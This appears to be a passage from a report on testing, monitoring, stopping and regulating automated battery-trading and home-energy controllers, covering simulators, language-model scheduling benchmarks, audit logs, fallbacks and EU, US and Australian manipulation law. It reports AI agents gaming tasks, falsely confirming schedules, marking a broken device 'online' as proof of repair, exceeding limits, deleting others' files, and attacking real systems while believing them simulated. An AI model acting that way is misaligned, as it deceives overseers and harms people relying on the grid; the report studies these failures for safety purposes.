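If a long test has no failures, the highest daily failure rate compatible with that result is about 3 divided by the number of days tested. A simulated year without failures is therefore compatible with up to about three failures a year. Showing that failures happen less than once a year takes about 1,100 days without a failure, and showing that they happen less than once in ten years takes about 11,000.

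The days must also be independent. A thousand copies of a battery on the same simulated evening face the same weather and prices, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand different evenings. If failures come in cold spells that last a week, 365 days contain only 52 independent weeks. The calculation then allows about three bad weeks a year instead of three bad days.

Testing difficult days on purpose is more efficient. Suppose failures occur only on cold, windless days, which make up 2% of the year. A random year of testing contains only about seven of them. If the tester instead simulates 300 different days of this kind without a failure, the failure rate on such days is at most 1%, or about one failure in 14 years. This works only if the tester has correctly identified the dangerous conditions and the simulator can produce them.

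### What simulators represent and omit

No simulator described here covers the whole test sequence. CityLearn began as a shared test environment for controllers in buildings, and *CityLearn v2* (2024) included power outages. Version 3 adds data faults, households that join or leave, deadlines for appliances and power limits for each building. Its electricity prices come from the scenario's data and don't respond to demand. It can simulate several communities at once, but models them as electrically separate, so they can't overload a shared cable.

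Version 3 also pays for demand response, measured against a baseline of the community's average consumption in the hour before the event. This has the same weakness as the method that Enerwise exploited at Camden Yards, since a controller can charge batteries during that hour and then stop. A tester can therefore use the simulator to find out whether a controller inflates its baseline, provided they check consumption before events. Someone who trains a controller there and checks only its payments could teach it to inflate the baseline.

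Grid2Op simulates a high-voltage grid in which an agent prevents overloads, mainly by changing how lines connect at substations. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, compares agents by how long they keep the grid running and how often lines are overloaded. These measures suit control-room work, but Grid2Op has no market in which a battery could bid. The survey's greedy baseline agent, which picks the action with the best immediate result, kept the grid safer than the learning baselines but took much longer to compute. A test that doesn't include a simple agent for comparison can make a learning agent look better than it is.

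Market-clearing models calculate prices from bids, so they can reveal withholding. *MARLEM* (2026) does this for a local market in which many agents have batteries, and covers price volatility and grid stability as well as market efficiency. But a local market model doesn't reproduce a national imbalance price. The Belgian model calculates that price but doesn't include local cables. An owner of many home batteries would need to combine the two kinds of model or test the controller in each one separately.

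### Language models that schedule homes

*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* gives unusually detailed results on unsafe actions. Jonah and colleagues asked five language models to schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger, using archived British prices. They tested the models first on ordinary days and then in 13 scenarios in which the cheapest schedule conflicted with a limit, the request was impossible or a tool failed.

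| Model | Runs with the cheapest possible schedule, ordinary days | Compliance, difficult scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 36% | 50% |

GPT-4o-mini performed perfectly on ordinary days but exceeded a 9 kW household limit in every run that tested the limit. The charger draws 7.4 kW, so it can't run at the same time as either of the other two appliances without exceeding the limit, and all three have the same cheapest hours. The schedules that broke the rules looked much cheaper than the best permitted one. Jonah and colleagues selected GPT-4o-mini as the best model for later experiments, using a rule set in advance that prioritized results on ordinary days.

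Other failures were harder to notice. In one scenario, Claude and Gemini correctly named a 06:30 deadline but then chose a start time half an hour too late to meet it. Together, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3 invented schedules for 13 impossible requests. When Claude had to write its commands as ordinary text instead of in a structured format, it often confirmed a schedule for a single appliance without issuing any command, so a driver would not find out until morning that the car had not charged. A prompt that put limits ahead of cost helped in some cases, but with it, Llama-3.3 stopped reporting impossible requests altogether.

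Jonah and colleagues conclude that separate, rule-based software should check every schedule before it reaches a device. This is sound advice even if newer models make fewer of these mistakes, because the check takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model's explanation. *Grid-Agent* (2025), a system in which language models correct problems on simulated networks, similarly tests each fix in an isolated environment before applying it.

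Other home tests leave out some hard cases. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) acknowledges that its evaluation did not fully test conflicts between keeping costs low and meeting calendar deadlines. In *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026), one model's schedules cost 18.56% more than the optimum, but the simulation does not model battery charge level or electrical protection.

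### Language models that study the grid

Two benchmarks from June 2026 test agents on engineering studies, where a mistake could lead an operator to trust an unsafe grid. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti et al., 2026) gave agents a simulated grid with 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous outages. Each agent could check 80 pairs and had to report the 20 worst. GPT-5.5 found 30% of them on average. A simple script that first checked the lines already carrying the most power found 52%, and random choice found 8%. Another model, Command-R, found some severe cases but submitted a final report in only one of eight attempts. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for it.

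The benchmark also defines a "false-safe" rate, the share of dangerous outage pairs missing from the agent's checked report. This is worth measuring, but a report can list only 20 pairs and 52 are dangerous, so even a perfect report would have a false-safe rate of 62%. The grid model ignores voltage, so an outage that overloads no line can still be unsafe.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two tasks. In the first, agents had to repair a faulty model of a solar plant by changing four permitted settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. In the second, agents ranked ten short circuits by severity, simulated the worst three and tested remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed this task in every run, while a small Qwen model never did. Ten successes in ten runs are encouraging but, by the same calculation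 as before, compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

The repair task gives no credit for a model that passes after a forbidden edit. A battery test should likewise give no credit to a controller that breaks a limit, however much revenue it earns.

### Agents that cheat or misjudge where they are

General tests of language model agents suggest further problems to look for, although neither source cited here tested grid control. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using. Because rates vary so much between models, an owner who switches models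 should repeat the whole test sequence, even if the instructions and tools stay the same.

The other problem is that an agent may mistake a real system for a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehavior this severe.

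For a battery, the simplest precaution is to give the test software no password or network route to the live market, so that a mistaken agent can't place a real bid. The agent's instructions should also be the same in tests and in live use. If only the test version mentions a simulation, the agent's behavior in tests, good or bad, may not carry over to live use. Conventional optimizers don't have this problem, since they calculate the same bid from the same inputs wherever they run.

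### A trial at limited power

The last stage of testing runs real equipment at low power. The owner of a 100 MW battery might start at 5 MW, with the limit set in the battery's own control system, where the trading software can't change it. This stage reveals faults that a simulator built from the equipment's specifications would miss, such as Hornsdale's weak response after the firmware update.

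A small trial can also measure the battery's effect on the price. In the earlier example, each megawatt lowers the price by €1 per MWh, so 5 MW lowers it by €5. Suppose prices otherwise vary with a standard deviation of €30. If the owner discharges in 600 randomly chosen five-minute periods and stays idle in 600 others, the trial takes 100 hours. The difference in average price then has a standard error of about €1.70, which is small enough to detect the effect.

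However, 5 MW may never force the grid operator to use a more expensive reserve, while 100 MW may do so often. The owner should therefore raise the limit in steps, perhaps to 20 and then 50 MW, and return to simulation if the price moves more than the simulator predicted. Even a month without a failure at any one step is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% a day.

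## Monitoring, stopping and answering for a controller

A controller can pass many tests and still fail in rare cases, so its owner has to keep monitoring it after it goes live. If it does something harmful, the owner, the grid operator and the regulator will want to know why.

### Reconstructing a decision

The Californian battery sold its energy at 17:00 for $60 per MWh and was empty at 19:00, when it was due to deliver. The bids and meter readings show the early sale but not the reason. The controller may have sold early to collect compensation, or because it forecast a 19:00 price of $40 and expected to profit by buying back later. An investigator can rerun the decision with compensation removed from the objective. If the controller then keeps the battery charged, the compensation caused the early sale. If it still sells, the forecast is the more likely cause.

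The rerun works only if the owner has kept everything the decision depended on.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their time of arrival | A price that was wrong, late or missing |
| Forecast | Whether the decision looked sensible at the time |
| Software version and settings | An update that changed the behavior, as at Hornsdale |
| Objective and limits in force | The payment or penalty that tipped the decision |
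| Bid or command, before and after any filter | Attempts to break a limit |
| Delivered power and state of charge | Equipment that did something else |
| Human overrides, with a name and reason | Decisions that a person made |

A controller that bids every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. At 100 kB per decision, the records take up about 10 GB, so storage is cheap for a single battery. For a fleet of homes, privacy is a harder problem than storage, because the records reveal when people are out.

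Measurements of delivered power should come from a meter that the controller can't write to. Otherwise the controller could repeat the mistake of the home agent that marked a broken plug "online" and then cited that status as proof of the repair.

A language model, unlike a conventional optimizer, may give different answers to the same inputs, so the owner also has to save its exact output and the text its tools returned. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes the difficulty of reproducing AI behavior to data, configurations and policies as well as to the models' randomness. Each agent also needs its own account, or the log will mix its commands with those of human traders. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that three-quarters of organizations say they don't fully oversee the accounts of agents and other AI tools, but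 that figure isn't specific to electricity companies.

There is little evidence on how many electricity companies could reconstruct an AI system's decision. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes one expert's opinion that most utilities could not establish what an AI system had read or done, or why.

New York is starting to collect better information. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and disclose their AI policies. The order opens an inquiry and contains no findings about how well utilities supervise their software, although the headline of *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. The commission defines AI to include machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or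 decisions for objectives set by people (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). That seems broad enough to include a conventional battery optimizer. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (Afreen, 2026) reports that utilities must also file reports twice a year and state what kind of model they use.

An inventory will show that a controller exists, but not whether anyone could reconstruct its decisions. The order applies to utilities, so it may not cover independent battery owners and aggregators.

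### Warning signs

Each party sees only part of a controller's behavior.

| | Warning signs it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Sites that switch within seconds of each other, imbalances that reverse within minutes, weak or late reserves | The software and objective behind each site |
| Market monitor | Compensation that exceeds market revenue, batteries that are empty when a sale is due, bids that change together | Forecasts, the value the software puts on stored energy, and often the software provider |
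| Owner | Profit that depends on one settlement rule, a growing number of filtered commands, new behavior after an update | Other owners' controllers and the combined effect on the grid |

Ownership records can also mislead a market monitor. In Eschenbaum's tests, when a battery held back, 83% of the resulting benefit to others with the same provider went to different owners. Ordinary monitoring treats those owners as independent competitors. The provider can see all its clients' bids at once, but it depends on those clients for income.

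An alarm also has to be accurate enough for people to keep reading it. A monitor that checks 52 batteries every five minutes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the checks produces about 15 false alarms a day. ACER, the EU agency that monitors wholesale energy markets, receives more than 80 million transaction records daily. According to its *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), ACER notified national regulators of 25 instances of suspicious behavior in the year to March 2026. That figure doesn't show how much suspicious behavior ACER missed.

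ACER (2026) reports that 73% of 70 voters at a June 2026 workshop agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated market surveillance. In another vote, 91% of 74 voters wanted closer cooperation between authorities, for example on balancing markets.

### Stopping without a second disturbance

Switching off a large fleet all at once can do more harm than the fault that prompted it. Suppose a bad update reaches an autobidder that runs 2,000 MW of batteries, all discharging at full power. If the provider stops them together, the grid loses 2,000 MW within seconds. If the provider lowers their output evenly over 20 minutes, the grid loses 500 MW in each five-minute auction, and other plants have time to replace it.

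A safe stop also depends on each battery's stored energy and commitments. At 19:00, the 100 MW example battery holds 130 MWh. It is discharging at 80 MW under a sale that ends at 20:00, and it is also committed to provide 20 MW of upward reserve until 21:00. The rest of the sale takes 80 MWh and the reserve could take up to 40 MWh, so the battery can meet both commitments with 10 MWh to spare. An immediate stop would break both. If the battery held only 110 MWh, it would be 10 MWh short, and the fallback would have to buy back part of the sale or warn the grid operator that some of the reserve is missing.

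The owner can write the fallback in advance. As in the default for a failed price feed, the battery would deliver what it has sold and make no new trades, except to cover a shortfall. It would also keep 20 MWh stored for each remaining hour of reserve, limit changes in output to 10 MW a minute except when responding to the grid's frequency, and go idle only at 21:00, when the last commitment ends.

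This suits a fault in the trading software. But if the battery is overheating, its protection system has to disconnect it at once, even if the battery is committed to providing a service.

Stopping a fleet of charging cars removes demand and raises the grid's frequency. The cars still need their energy by morning, so the fallback has to restart their charging at different times.

The fallback should run in the equipment's own control system, where faulty trading software can't block it. The owner should rehearse it at low power, so that it isn't first tested in an emergency, and decide in advance who may trigger it at night.

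### Algorithmic trading rules in the EU

The main EU law on wholesale energy trading is *Regulation (EU) No 1227/2011* (2011), known as REMIT. A 2024 revision added rules for algorithmic trading, in which a computer algorithm determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The definition includes software that doesn't learn, such as a program that places orders based on two price thresholds.

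Article 5a requires companies that trade this way to set suitable trading limits, prevent erroneous orders, test and monitor their systems, and prepare for failures. They must notify their national regulator and ACER. The regulator can ask for a description of their strategies, limits, controls and tests, and companies must keep records of these for five years.

British financial rules are similar and also require records of the orders placed, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Algorithmic trading in commodity derivatives*. Neither list mentions forecasts or price inputs, so a company could keep every document on the EU list and still be unable to rerun the decision to sell at 17:00. However, the records must be sufficient for the regulator to monitor compliance, and a strict regulator could interpret that to include inputs.

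In its *REMIT Quarterly*, ACER counted only 671 declared algorithmic traders among 21,169 registered companies, or about 3%. Automated systems accounted for 70% of volumes on the exchange EPEX in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. Comparing these percentages overstates the gap in declarations, because only 1,655 companies traded intraday electricity in the first quarter of 2026, and a few large traders could account for most of the automated volume. Some owners may also assume that their software supplier has to make the declaration, but under ACER's guidance, a company that trades with an outside vendor's software must declare it.

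From 29 October 2027, reports to ACER will include a code for the algorithm behind each transaction. This could help regulators find competitors that share software, but only if the codes can be traced to a provider.

Passive balancing fits these rules poorly because they define algorithmic trading in terms of orders, and a battery that follows the imbalance price can change its output without placing one. The ban on manipulation is broader and includes "any other behaviour relating to wholesale energy products". REMIT does not cover most households' supply contracts, but it does cover the wholesale trades an aggregator makes using those households' flexibility.

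### Manipulation rules in three jurisdictions

For most trading, the European Union defines manipulation by its effect. An order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Only attempted manipulation requires intent. If an order pushes the price to an artificial level, the trader can avoid liability by showing that its reasons were legitimate and that it followed accepted market practice.

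American law depends more on the company's state of mind. FERC's 2006 anti-manipulation rule prohibits fraud and deceit in wholesale electricity markets, and FERC must show that the company acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. In the baseline cases and at J.P. Morgan, people designed the schemes, so investigators could look for emails, spreadsheets and witnesses. With an autobidder, they would have to look at its objective, its test results and what the owner did after a warning. An owner who learns that most of a battery's profit comes from compensation for undelivered energy, and leaves the software running for six months, is much easier to call reckless than one who never had that information.

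Another FERC rule bars sellers from giving grid operators false or misleading information, even unintentionally, unless they exercised due diligence to prevent it. The rule could cover an offer of energy that a battery doesn't hold, but probably not an accurate bid that exploits a bad formula.

Australia's National Electricity Rules prohibit false or misleading bids. A bid breaks the rule if the bidder doesn't genuinely intend to honor it or has no reasonable basis for it. If an autobidder offers 100 MW from an empty battery, the bid has no reasonable basis, whatever anyone intended. The current wording replaced a "good faith" test after the regulator lost a case in 2011 against the generator Stanwell over its rebids.

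A high bid that the battery can and will honor is not misleading, even if it keeps prices up, so a ban on misleading bids does not cover it. The AEMC, the Australian rule-making commission, regards algorithmic bidding as already pervasive and the market as increasingly vulnerable to algorithmic collusion. According to Eschenbaum's summary, the AEMC holds that policy has to weigh that risk against the efficiency that AI brings.

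### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. Its recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the system to function. AI software that prevents a transformer from overloading could qualify. An autobidder that only maximizes revenue probably wouldn't, even if its bids could destabilize the grid. A fixed rule written entirely by people doesn't count as AI under the Act.

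High-risk systems must log events automatically, and a person must be able to stop them in a safe state. Their users must keep the logs for at least six months, compared with five years under REMIT. The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so companies need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

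### When no person intended the manipulation

Suppose an autobidder learns that charging for one minute raises the price for the whole quarter-hour, and then charges this way every evening. Even if nobody asked for this or knew about it, responsibility under REMIT falls first on the company that trades.

| Arrangement | Who answers first | Others with duties |
|---|---|---|
| An owner trades with licensed software | The owner | The software provider has no trading duties if it only supplies the program |
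| An aggregator sells the flexibility of 10,000 homes | The aggregator | Households don't trade in the wholesale market |
| A specialist firm trades for the owner | Depends on whose name is on the trades | The firm must monitor the trades it executes |
| A client sends orders through another company's market account | The client, for its strategy | The account holder must oversee the access it provides |

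The duty in the third row applies to anyone who executes trades professionally. Nord Pool's *Market surveillance newsletter* (2024) explains that they must have procedures to prevent and discover manipulation. In the fourth row, ACER warns that supervision is harder because the company behind the strategy may not be the one that owns the account.

An owner who is fined could try to recover the money from the software provider, but the contract may limit what the provider owes. When owners share the same software, this puts most of the burden on the wrong party, because each owner sees only its own bids, while the provider can see whether its clients together are raising the price. Regulators could require large autobidder providers to check for this, as firms that execute trades already must.

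Two American criminal cases from financial markets are precedents for who answers for a program, though both involved human intentions. In 2015, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of using software to place orders he meant to cancel. His programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for, which helped prove intent. In 2019, prosecutors tried the programmer Jitesh Thakkar, who had written software for another manipulative trader. The judge acquitted him on one charge, the jury couldn't agree on the others, and prosecutors dropped the case. A trader's request to a programmer may therefore help convict the trader but be hard to use against the software's supplier. If an autobidder is told only to maximize revenue, there may be no such request.

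### Liability for intent or for effect

The case for requiring intent is that honest trading also moves prices. A battery owner who buys a lot of power before a forecast storm raises the price, and if the storm misses, the purchase looks like a false signal of scarcity. If every such mistake risked a fine, owners might keep their batteries out of the market when the grid most needs them. It also seems unfair to treat a typing error the same way as deliberate manipulation.

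The case for judging effect rather than intent is that customers lose the same amount whether or not the owner meant to exploit a rule. An intent rule would also make owners safer from liability if they didn't understand their software or keep logs. Intent is also hard to prove. Suppose a controller earns €1 million by exploiting a rule, and regulators detect half of such cases. If the effect is enough for liability, repayment and fines have to total more than €2 million to make the exploit unprofitable on average. If regulators must also prove intent and succeed in one detected case out of five, the total has to exceed €10 million.

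European regulators have already applied the effect test to mistakes. Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* describes a growing number of decisions that penalize erroneous orders as manipulation, although all the cases until then appeared to involve human traders. The ACER report lists a Finnish manipulation decision of December 2025 against Kinect Energy Sweden, and the proposed fine is before the Market Court. The list doesn't describe the conduct, which was probably the mistaken bid of November 2023. If so, the court may have to decide how large a fine an honest error warrants.

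Spain has penalized manipulation that was carried out by software but intended by people. In 2024, its regulator sanctioned Neuro Energia y Gestion, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia, whose bots had sent large numbers of orders to the intraday market. Most of the orders were allegedly not genuine and didn't meet the exchange's minimum requirements. According to ACER, the aim was to slow the exchange's computers so that the companies' real orders would be first in the queue when new capacity to France opened. The decisions are open to appeal. In March 2023, the exchange had started ranking orders by price instead of arrival time, which removed the reward for flooding the queue. Under the old rule, a learning controller rewarded for successful sales could have learned to do the same as the bots, if it could choose how many orders to send.

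No public decision seems to involve a controller that worked out a manipulative strategy by itself. The closest case without intent is Synergy's software error in Western Australia, for which the company paid A$1.2 million, more than it had earned from the error.

A regulator can combine the two approaches by separating repayment from punishment. A company would return whatever its controller gained from a prohibited effect and pay a fine that depended on how carefully it had tested, limited and monitored the software. The Hornsdale case came close to this, with a repayment and a separate penalty that took the lack of monitoring into account.
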